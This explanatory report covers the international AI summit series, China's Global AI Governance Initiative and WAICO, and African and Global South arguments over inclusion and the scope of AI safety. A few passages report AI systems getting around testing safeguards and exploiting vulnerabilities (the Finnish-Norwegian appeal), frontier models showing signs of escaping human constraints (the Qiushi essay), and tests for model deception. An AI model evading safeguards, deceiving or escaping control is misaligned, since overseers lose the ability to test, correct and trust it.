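# Global South and Chinese positions on what the international AI summits should focus on

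## How the AI summits began and what they have been about

The international AI summits are meetings at which governments discuss how to handle artificial intelligence. The first took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed, and Geneva comes next. No treaty created the series, and it has no permanent secretariat. A government offers to host, sets the agenda and sends the invitations. Ministers, company executives, researchers and campaigners meet for a day or two, and willing governments endorse a non-binding statement.

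The focus of each summit depends a great deal on the host. Over four summits it has moved from the dangers of the most advanced AI towards adoption and economic development, and governments disagree about whether it should have. The Global South has a particular stake in that question. The term covers the countries of Africa, Latin America and developing Asia, which often want different things. It is a political label, and people disagree about which countries it includes, and especially about whether it includes China. Some writers prefer "Global Majority".

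### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts that in 2018 a House of Lords committee suggested a global meeting in London on the ethical use of AI, which it hoped would take place by the end of 2019. No government acted until after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which raised doubts about Britain's light-touch approach to regulation. Rishi Sunak's government set up an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, and called the AI Safety Summit for 1 and 2 November 2023.

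The Bletchley summit focused on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. About 150 people attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The main product was the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding text and the first major international declaration on AI safety signed by both the United States and China. The UK also commissioned a group led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the field, to report on the state of the science.

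On the second day a smaller group agreed that governments should help test the next generation of models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists leaders from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the UK, who were joined by executives from ten AI companies and laboratories. The list does not include China, India or any African or Latin American government.

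South Korea and the UK co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. The summit kept safety on the agenda and added innovation. It is best remembered for the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which companies developing AI on several continents promised to present their plans for managing risk at the next summit.

No summit after Bletchley had "safety" in its title. France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, with India as co-chair. Its tracks included the future of work, and innovation and culture. The main text was a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and the UK declined to sign. India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first of the series in the Global South. Its main product was the non-binding New Delhi Declaration.

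Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI* gives each meeting a label: existential risk at Bletchley, innovation and security in Seoul, economic and societal impact in Paris, development and inclusion in New Delhi. The labels are a decent rough guide, but the first is too strong. Existential risk is the possibility that AI threatens humanity's survival or future. It is the extreme case of catastrophic risk, the chance that advanced AI causes mass harm through misuse or loss of human control. The governments at Bletchley wrote about catastrophe but did not use the word "existential" in their declaration.

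### What the governments agreed at Bletchley

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) opens with the benefits of AI and ties them to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. It then covers risks in everyday life, in areas such as housing, employment, education and justice. The signatories listed fairness, privacy, bias and human rights among the issues at stake and affirmed "the necessity and urgency of addressing them".

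The Bletchley Declaration turned to frontier AI only after these points. It saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the models' most significant capabilities. People could misuse a model on purpose, or a model could fail to follow human intent. The declaration expressed most concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. It attributed the risks partly to the fact that nobody fully understands these capabilities, which makes them hard to predict, and called deepening that understanding "especially urgent".

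The declaration calls everyday harms urgent and frontier harms especially urgent. That difference in wording is slight, but the governments' commitments focus more clearly on frontier AI. Their agenda "for addressing frontier AI risk" is to build a shared scientific understanding of AI safety risks and to develop national policies to deal with them. They also resolved to support an international research network on frontier AI safety.

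The signatories gave development about one sentence. They noted the importance of "bridging the digital divide", the gap between those with good access to digital technology and those without, and welcomed policies that "could help developing countries strengthen AI capacity building". Capacity building means help with skills, data, institutions and compute (the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI) so that a country can build, use and govern the technology. The governments "resolve" to act on frontier risk but only "welcome" what others might do on capacity building, though they attached no money or deadline to the frontier items either.

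Separately from the declaration, the UK, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced an £80 million programme, AI for Development, to work with innovators and institutions in Africa. The discussions were broader than the declaration. According to the UK government's summary, participants differed over which risks should come first. Some ranked access to data and compute among the most critical enablers of AI safety, and others pointed out that developing countries may lack the technology to design AI but will still feel its effects. But the question of who benefits from AI and who is protected from its harms is last on the summary's list of eight more ambitious policy matters for later meetings.

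Twenty-eight countries and the European Union were represented. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only ones of Africa's more than fifty states to attend. Brazil and Chile came from Latin America, and India, Indonesia and the Philippines from developing Asia. China also attended, as did Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Türkiye, which some people would count as part of the Global South and others would not.

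### The case for staying with frontier AI

The dispute ever since has been over whether the summits should focus on catastrophic risks from frontier AI or on access to the technology, development, and the harms that AI already does. Time is scarce, since heads of government and the chief executives of AI companies are in one room for perhaps two days a year. Participants at Bletchley noted that work on one does not rule out work on the other. A government with many ministries can plainly do both, but this is harder at a two-day meeting with one main text to negotiate.

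Shortly before the Paris summit, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) made the fullest argument for focusing the summits on frontier AI, in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. They argued that the OECD, the G7 and the UN all deal with AI in general, while only the summits were dedicated to the most capable systems, which could pose risks of their own. If the summits drifted into general AI policy, they would duplicate existing work and leave no forum dedicated to those systems.

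The memo also argues for a narrow scope, because international bodies make progress when everyone knows what they are for. Its example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer and succeeded partly because it covered little else. A summit on advanced AI needs only a few participants, chiefly the governments with jurisdiction over the leading developers and the developers themselves. Adding misinformation, general cybersecurity and the future of work would require many more technology companies to attend, and they would bring disputes over matters like social media regulation.

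Velasco and colleagues argue that the narrow format had worked. The companies' promises in Seoul came with a deadline because the Paris summit was already scheduled. Velasco and colleagues also credit the first two summits with national safety institutes, the Bengio report and stronger safety teams inside AI companies. This is the hardest part of their case to check. The company commitments were voluntary, and promising to present a plan does not in itself make a model safer.

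Events in 2026 have added to the case for focusing on frontier AI. In September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched an appeal, set out in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. They want mandatory safety testing, shared reporting of incidents and possibly a UN-backed institution, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed.

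Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, has addressed a version of the argument directly to poorer countries, focusing on who can respond when something goes wrong. Companies may build the models in a couple of places, he said, but "the risk can travel anywhere". Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that he cited World Bank figures of 500 computer security incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income countries. If that is right, the countries with the least say over frontier AI are also the worst placed to absorb an accident with it. One camp has concluded from this that the summits should put frontier safety first, and the other that they should put capacity first.

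The case for focusing the summits on frontier AI is most open to criticism over membership. Velasco and colleagues propose splitting the summits into two tracks, one on the governance of advanced AI and one on AI in the public interest, with a wider set of countries in the second. Entry to the first track would depend on criteria such as national AI capability, jurisdiction over the developers and concentration of expert talent, and its members would choose the hosts from among themselves. On those criteria, most governments of the Global South would be in the second track and have no vote on who hosts. The proposal's thirty authors, who do not necessarily agree with every recommendation, include Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, so it is not simply a Western proposal.

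### A forum open to every state

The UN has meanwhile created a forum that, unlike the summits, is open to every member state. The General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by resolution, following a commitment in the Global Digital Compact of 2024. Its first session met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first international AI forum in which all 193 member states took part. Attendance may have been slightly lower, since La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported people from more than 170 countries. Either figure is far higher than the number of countries at Bletchley. UN Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any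 discussion on AI (allAfrica, 2026).

The agenda had four themes: the opportunities and implications of AI; the AI divide; safe, secure and trustworthy AI; and human rights and human oversight. A 40-member scientific panel, which Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair, presented its first report. According to the report, the United States had roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China had 15%. The panel also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind.

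More than 1,500 written submissions came in during the preparations, and governments were the only group to rank capacity building first. Most of the other groups, which included companies, academics and civil society, ranked safety first. This is suggestive evidence in the dispute, but the submissions were not a vote. The result is also perhaps unsurprising, since most of the world's governments are those of developing countries.

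Tanner and colleagues summarise a later discussion in which some participants found the Dialogue's Geneva session abstract. The Dialogue also has a mandate to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. In the same month as the Geneva session, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body started by China and based in Shanghai. China had set out its principles for governing AI worldwide in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit.

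Other initiatives have also begun to fill the gap that Velasco and colleagues described. On 9 November 2026 a group of leaders issued the Paris Call, a joint declaration on AI safety and security. Two weeks later Barbados, a small developing state, and the UN held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, outside the main series. Guterres asked governments there for a common framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight, and he wants it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The programme included AI capacity as part of safety, and the summit produced an appeal for more investment in capacity in the Global South and a proposal for regional pools of AI chips that countries could share.

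### Geneva, June 2027

The fifth summit of the main series will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the sixth in 2028. The Swiss theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from the Swiss communications office, gives two priorities: AI as a driver of "prosperity and progress for all", and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Neither priority mentions frontier models, though the office adds that the framework should stay open to new developments. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, will help shape the programme as the government's delegate. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the expected cost of the main event at around 6 million Swiss francs and says sponsors will have no influence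 on the agenda.

Swiss ministers have stressed different things to different audiences. When the Swiss Federal Council first discussed hosting, in June 2025, it wanted to highlight international law and fundamental rights. At the UN Dialogue in July 2026, the responsible minister, Albert Rösti, said that Switzerland would press the question of how everyone, including developing countries, can take part in AI. In September he told a business and technology forum in Bern that the summit's most important goal was to show that Switzerland is the best place to invest in AI projects (Netzwoche, *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel*, 2026).

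## China's position: equal rights to develop AI, under human control

China came to the Bletchley summit with its own proposals, the Global AI Governance Initiative. President Xi Jinping had presented it in Beijing on 18 October 2023, at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. In The Times the following month, China's ambassador to the UK explained the initiative's eleven proposals, grouping them into four on developing AI, three on its security and four on governing it (Zheng, 2023, *Chinese Ambassador to the UK Zheng Zeguang Publishes an Article*).

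### What the initiative proposes

*Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's foreign ministry, begins with a call for all countries to "put equal emphasis on development and security". The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety. It covers terrorist misuse of AI, theft of personal data, and systems that escape their operators' control.

China's central claim on development is that all countries have "equal rights to develop and use AI", whatever their "size, strength, or social system". "Social system" is diplomatic language for a country's type of political system, such as a liberal democracy or a one-party state, so the clause protects China as well as small or poor countries. China also asks companies that sell AI abroad to obey local law, and it opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's internal affairs. The text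 lists democracy and freedom among humanity's common values but does not include the phrase "human rights", which the Bletchley signatories used.

The security proposals would have governments test AI systems according to their level of risk and regulate the riskier ones more strictly. They would also have developers make their systems easier to explain and predict, and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". That was strong language for October 2023, but the initiative doesn't define control, set a threshold at which a system becomes too risky, or make anyone responsible for checking. It also doesn't treat frontier models separately.

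China wants developing countries to have more representation and voice in governing AI, and richer countries to help them close the gap. It also supports "discussions within the United Nations framework" about setting up an international institution to govern the technology, a much weaker position than proposing one.

The fourth proposal responds to US chip export controls. In it, China opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries from developing AI, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. The proposal does not mention the United States, but the Biden administration had tightened its controls on advanced AI chips the day before Xi's speech, and Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) interprets the clause as a reference to those controls. Officials rarely write a diplomatic text in a day, so the clause is more likely aimed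 at the whole policy than at that one update. The clause on equal rights supports the same complaint, because withholding chips from a country limits what it can develop.

Chinese officials still use this language. In October 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. A reporter told the Chinese foreign ministry that the rule would require exporters to get a licence to send such chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia or Brazil, where Washington sees a risk of diversion to China. The ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called this "economic coercion" that would disrupt global supply chains, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on November 17, 2026*. Several of the affected countries are developing countries, which gives China's complaint a wider audience.

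### China at the four summits

Britain's invitation to China caused a row in the governing party. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, wrote to Rishi Sunak asking him to reconsider and work with allies instead. Sunak replied that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. His own government had described China as an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge", as Chatham House pointed out, and had kept the Chinese company Huawei out of Britain's 5G network. China accepted the invitation, but two days before the summit a withdrawal still seemed possible, partly because of the new chip controls.

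China sent Wu Zhaohui, vice-minister of science and technology, to the UK summit, where he spoke at the opening plenary. Gale and Xing (2023) reported in *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway* that he presented Xi's initiative, called for stronger management of AI's risks and said that the Global South should have more say. According to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, the delegation also wanted to give development and security equal importance and to have a mechanism with "universal participation". In these two accounts, both from Chinese state media, the delegation talked more about who should govern AI than about its risks.

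China nevertheless endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, catastrophic harm included, though it was not part of the second day's testing plan.

China did not sign the ministers' statement at Seoul in May 2024, for reasons that remain unclear, although the Chinese developer Zhipu AI joined the voluntary company commitments there. In Paris, China endorsed the main statement, unlike the United States and the UK.

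*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* quotes a participant in the New Delhi summit who thought that "Chinese participation was almost nonexistent", and attributes this to the summit's clash with Chinese New Year. That may be the full explanation. China still endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, as did the United States, Fortune (2026) reported.

China signed the Bletchley Declaration, the most safety-focused of the four summit texts, so it does not avoid texts simply because they are about safety.

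### The forums China built alongside

China has put more visible effort into forums that it leads or helped to create. In 2024 it steered a resolution on capacity building through the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by consensus. It also set up a Group of Friends, an informal coalition of interested states, and published an action plan. In October 2026 China released a progress report on that plan, which Guo describes in *Foreign Ministry: More Countries Welcome to Join the World AI Cooperation Organization* (Li and Xie, 2026). On his account, access to technology is the starting point, and the goal is for every country to have the underlying capacity to develop AI for itself rather than only buy it from others.

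WAICO came out of this work. Premier Li Qiang proposed it on 26 July 2025, and CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, presented the proposal as a response to the Global South's call to close the digital divide. For almost a year no country formally announced that it would join, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The first 29 members, including China, signed the agreement to establish it on 16 July 2026. Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the foreign ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

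WAICO had 38 founding members by 9 November, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026*. Asked about the Chinese legislature's decision to ratify the agreement, Guo said China was "taking the lead" in ratifying and would keep working to get the organisation physically running. So WAICO had a legal text, a host city and a list of members, but few operations yet.

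According to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a Council of members makes WAICO's decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The organisation's three priorities are capacity building, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN. Any state may join. The founding agreement also includes a general aim of safe and trustworthy AI.

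WAICO sits outside the UN system, as Caixin Global noted, even though the Chinese government had wanted discussions about an institution "within the United Nations framework". Guterres did not seem to object. He attended the signing and, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and said that a handful of countries or companies could not be left to govern the technology.

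China's promises so far are fairly modest. It will offer developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, or about 1,000 a year in total. It will also open centres for applying AI with regional blocs such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and install an AI weather-warning system in 30 countries. At the same conference, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power. None of the pledges Caixin Global lists is specifically for computing power.

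### Who joined, and who endorsed New Delhi

WAICO's membership extends beyond China's allies. Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Iran and Venezuela signed the agreement by the end of July, but so did Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia, South Africa and Vietnam. No G7 member signed, nor did India. Of the three African states that attended Bletchley, Kenya signed, while Nigeria and Rwanda did not.

Many governments have joined both China's organisation, WAICO, and India's declaration. Brazil and Indonesia have joined both, as have Ethiopia, Iran and Russia, going by the New Delhi endorsers that The Patriot names. Pakistan was among the first to sign up to WAICO, and its deputy prime minister travelled to Shanghai for the ceremony, but it is missing from the New Delhi list, as The Times of India's *Delhi Declaration* reported. Pakistan's hostile relations with India and close ties with China are a more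 plausible reason for this than any disagreement about AI.

This overlap is evidence against the idea that the Global South is dividing into Chinese and Indian camps. But endorsing a non-binding declaration requires almost nothing of a government, and joining WAICO has required little so far. A government that wants training, investment and a chance to be heard has good reason to do both.

China is still recruiting, and in November 2026 Foreign Minister Wang Yi invited more countries along the Mekong river to join, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on November 5, 2026*. Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Vietnam had already signed, so the invitation was in effect addressed to Thailand, which is also named in the new US chip rule.

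### The dispute over China's motives

Critics suspect that China talks about development to gain influence and weaken export controls. CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), a podcast from a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes the American question about WAICO as whether it is "a geopolitical instrument or a multilateral public good".

The critics have a good case about China's influence. China proposed WAICO, hosts it and will presumably supply much of the training and technology. SESEC compares the organisation to the Belt and Road and notes that most members have limited technical capabilities. Engineers who learn on Chinese systems may well work to Chinese standards, even if no member votes to adopt them. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to Chinese-led standards in practice.

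Defenders of China's approach mostly reply that developing countries benefit. Guterres praised China's open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, as valuable for the world. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, welcomed China's leadership and offered to host a regional office, though Kazakhstan has its own reasons for wanting one. The reply has some merit, because a training place is useful to the person who gets it whatever the motives of the government that pays for it, so China can gain influence while its partners gain skills. A better test of WAICO will be whether the other members can outvote China in the Council and whether they remain free to buy from American or European suppliers.

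Critics who dismiss a call for equal access because it is self-interested would also have to dismiss many of other countries' calls for safety. When the American developer Anthropic issued a warning about AI risk in September 2026, Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, wrote that people should take the warning seriously, but not use it as cover for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

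The charge about export controls is weaker. China openly says it wants the controls lifted, but if its diplomacy was meant to loosen them, it has failed, since the United States tightened them again three years after Xi's speech. China's reported conduct also weakens the charge. At the briefing on 9 November, a reporter cited a Reuters story that about 600,000 advanced Nvidia chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports. Guo neither confirmed nor denied it. If the story is right, China's leaders are not trying to get as many American chips as they can. They may care more about building an industry that does not depend on those chips, and about denying Washington the right to decide who gets them.

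### How seriously China takes catastrophic risk

Some of the strongest official language on this subject appeared in November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal. Qing Yuan (2026) wrote in *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan also warned that during an "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself, systems could develop goals that differ from what humans expect, which might even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website republished the first part of the essay, including this warning, on 27 November as *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026).

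The party prints such sentences in *Qiushi* deliberately, but this is one sentence in a long essay. The same paragraph covers deepfakes, automated attacks on water and power systems, and military algorithms that could turn a misjudgement into a war. Qing Yuan then gives as much attention to the gap between rich and poor countries, citing World Bank figures that a few developed countries have 87% of large AI models and 91% of venture capital in the field. Qing Yuan also criticises unnamed states for their export controls and their "small circles" outside the UN, saying these have eroded trust and stalled work on military AI and joint risk assessment. The essay does not make cooperation on safety conditional on lifting the controls, though a suspicious reader could take it that way.

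Qing Yuan proposes safety "red lines", systems for monitoring and emergency response, and AI that always stays under human control. Because broad agreement is out of reach for now, Qing Yuan wants cooperation to start with the least sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. This is a reasonable way to build trust between rivals, but it delays dealing with the risk to human survival, and according to the essay the technology moves much faster than the negotiations.

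Xi has raised human control of AI with the United States, whose companies lead the field. At the White House on 24 September 2026, he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while President Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). The two still agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, and Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

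US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how this would work.

China's concern about human control of AI is probably real. China has demanded such control since its 2023 initiative, before Trump returned to office, and the demand does little to win over developing countries, which mostly ask China for other things. Still, Xi risks little by calling for safety cooperation with Trump, who rejects global rules, and China has not yet committed to any limit on its own frontier developers in these talks. China has also kept the concern largely separate from its offer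 to the Global South. Xi raises human control with Washington, while WAICO's three work priorities do not include testing frontier models.

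## African and other Global South calls for inclusion and a wider meaning of safety

China argues its case at the summits as a country with leading AI developers of its own, which few other Global South governments can do. Officials and researchers from the other countries have mostly pressed two demands. They want a seat where governments set the agenda, and they want that agenda to focus on access to compute, AI that works in local languages, jobs, and the harms that people already suffer. Both demands often come up in the same speech, but a government can get one without the other. The three African governments at Bletchley had seats, for example, yet little of the summit's declaration was about development.

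### The argument over seats

Shortly before Bletchley, Sumaya Nur Adan's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* set out why rich countries prefer to discuss AI among themselves. Small groups of similar countries agree faster. An agreement among the few that host the leading AI companies could deal with most of the global risk, which is close to the case Velasco and colleagues later made for a narrow summit. Other countries may also adopt the rules later, as when more than 130 countries eventually joined the plan for a global minimum tax on companies, which started in the OECD and the G20.

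Adan thought these arguments had merit but that policymakers underrated the case for inclusion. Part of that case is that a system a company releases in one country can spread misinformation or displace workers in any other, so it is only fair that people there have a say in the rules. Another part is local knowledge, since workers in some of these countries gather and label data for AI companies, and local experts have dealt with problems that are rarer in rich countries.

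Some rules fail unless every state follows them, and this is the argument for inclusion most likely to persuade someone who cares only about catastrophic risk. AI is getting cheaper to build, and knowledge of how to build it is spreading. If one country lets someone publish a tool that helps design biological weapons, every other country is exposed. Adan notes that such tools need comparatively little compute.

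A defender of small groups could answer that the first meeting can still be small if everyone is brought in eventually. Adan replies that early texts set the terms of the debate. Countries that join later may mistrust those terms, especially if rules against spreading a technology look like rules against development. Adan cites as precedents two failed agreements led by major economies, one on investment and one on counterfeiting. These precedents are weak because opposition within Europe was a major reason both failed.

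Adan also warned that China would court the countries that Western governments left out. But Kenya joined WAICO even though it had been at Bletchley, so inviting a country evidently doesn't guarantee its loyalty.

### Who has taken part

The most quoted figures come from *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a UN advisory body. The report examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries were party to all of them, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were party to none. Chesterman, the advisory body's principal researcher, identifies the seven countries as the members of the G7 in *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026). The count covers only the more selective discussions, where the governments with the most influence over AI companies meet. It leaves out UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI and two General Assembly resolutions,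 so the 118 countries had not missed every discussion of AI.

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025) cites the *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025) as showing that only six of the 40 countries it scores had signed all five key international declarations and initiatives on AI safety. The six are France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Yi Zeng co-led the World Internet Conference publication and wrote the index's introduction.

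"Signed" and "safety" are loose terms here, because two of the five items are texts on military AI and another is attendance at the first meeting of the international network of AI safety institutes. The true number may also be higher than six, because the index lists only 11 of its 40 countries as backing the first military text, which about 60 states endorsed. The figure is weak evidence about the Global South in particular, since most of the European countries in the index fell short too. The only African country covered is South Africa, which had joined none of the five.

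Signatures are a poor measure of influence. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped to negotiate the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject, but none of them had signed it by July 2025. Okolo and Raji (2026) argue in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that countries should help to originate agreements instead of signing finished drafts or only observing.

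### An African agenda for safety

The fullest African case for a different agenda is *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, a white paper from August 2025 by Segun, Adams and colleagues. Twenty-five researchers wrote it, including Adan, and most of them are at African institutions. It defines AI safety as the field that deals with the security, ethical, socio-economic, environmental, technical and existential risks of frontier AI.

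They took three categories of risk (malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk) from the report on the science of AI safety that Bengio leads, and collected African cases of each from research and the press. They then reviewed national strategies, the African Union's strategy and data from the Global Index on Responsible AI, which is produced at the South African think tank where Segun and Adams work. They did not run a survey or experiment of their own.

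Their examples of malicious use include police facial recognition in Uganda, deepfakes that fraudsters in Ghana use to impersonate relatives in mobile-money scams, and AI-generated hate speech during the war in Tigray. They also worry about malfunctions in tools built on European and American data. The systemic risks they identify include the loss of outsourced office work, which employs many people in Kenya and Ghana, and heaps of electronic waste in Accra.

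Some of these cases fall well outside the definition. Conspiracy theories about Ebola did terrible damage in the Democratic Republic of Congo from 2018 to 2020, but that was before today's generative AI, and Ugandan police cameras are not frontier AI. The treatment of catastrophic risk is thin. Under their heading on loss of control, Segun and colleagues discuss drones, mercenaries and armed groups that might seize military systems, but not an AI that escapes its developers.

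The paper's best-known finding is that 11 of the 41 African countries measured (26.8%) showed concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability. A country counted if researchers found evidence of a government framework, a government action or an initiative from outside government. Only Kenya had evidence of all three. The threshold was low, since one university project was enough to meet it, but 30 countries still did not. The data run from November 2021 to November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, so they cannot show how African governments responded to it.

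The index's second edition covers the following two years and uses different measures. African countries averaged 22 out of 100, the lowest of any region, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. The center's researchers documented 170 cases of African frameworks covering some area of AI policy. Governments have been writing more policies, but only 21% of these cases were legally enforceable.

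Segun and colleagues make five proposals:

- an approach to AI policy that starts from human rights and the people most exposed to harm
- an African AI safety institute
- public education about AI
- an early-warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with tests in at least 25 African languages
- an annual African Union forum, which would also bargain collectively with technology companies

Of these, the institute matters most for the summits, because it would give African governments their own evidence to bring. Kenya is the only African member of the international network of safety institutes, and it has no institute of its own. An African institute would need compute. Segun and colleagues report that less than 1% of the world's supercomputers are in Africa, which makes it hard for African groups to run large automated tests of frontier models. The World Internet Conference adds that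 a graphics processor, the main chip used for AI, can cost African countries 10 to 30 times as much as it costs developed ones, relative to income. So African demands for compute are partly about being able to check other people's safety claims, as well as about industrial policy.

The early-warning system is riskier because a government could also use it to find its critics. It would monitor social media, messaging and radio in real time, including in countries whose leaders, as Segun and colleagues acknowledge, have a poor record of tolerating opposition.

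### What tests of models miss

Liz Orembo works at Research ICT Africa and sits on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), she separates model risks, which come from what a system can do, from deployment risks, which come from how institutions use it and on whom. Safety institutes mostly test for model risks such as deception, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. She calls these concerns legitimate, but argues that a model can pass every such test and still do harm elsewhere.

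Medical translation is one of Orembo's examples. In a hypothetical case, a new model passes a safety institute's tests for dangerous capabilities. A clinic then uses it to translate a prescription into a language that barely featured in its training data, and the word for an antibiotic comes out as the word for an insecticide. The patient cannot read the original, and nobody at the clinic knows both languages well enough to notice. If the patient comes to harm, there may be no regulator collecting such reports, so the people who design the next tests never hear of it and leave the language out again. The mistranslation is a real one, which Orembo takes from the preliminary report of the UN's scientific panel.

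This example only partly supports her distinction, because the mistranslation is a flaw in the model that a test in the right language would catch. Her example of credit scoring supports it better. A lender's software may reject a market trader because informal work leaves no payslips, yet the software could be working exactly as its designers intended. The harm comes from using it where many people work informally and have no way to appeal, which a test of the model alone would not find.

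Orembo concludes that Africa needs institutions that can produce safety evidence, as well as a place in existing forums. She doubts that all 54 African countries could build their own institutes, so she also proposes a regional one under the African Union. She reports that Costa Rica's science minister told the UN Dialogue in Geneva that when AI infrastructure is concentrated in a few places, so is the evidence about its risks. Pakistan's delegate complained that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards.

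### What African and Latin American governments have agreed

Official African texts emphasize development more than the researchers do. The African Union's Executive Council adopted the *Continental AI Strategy* in Accra in July 2024. The strategy's summary begins with AI's potential for "socio-economic transformation and cultural renaissance". Okolo and Raji list the four kinds of risk it covers: environmental risks; system-level risks, such as bias and breaches of privacy; structural risks, such as unemployment and unequal access; and risks to African values, including misinformation and the loss of indigenous knowledge. None of the four is specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

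The eleventh of the strategy's 15 areas for action covers technical standards for safety and security, and calls for governments to develop rules for "advanced and complex AI Systems". The strategy also proposes a yearly conference on AI safety and an expert group on peace and security, and the African Union has since appointed the experts. Member states do not have to follow any of this guidance.

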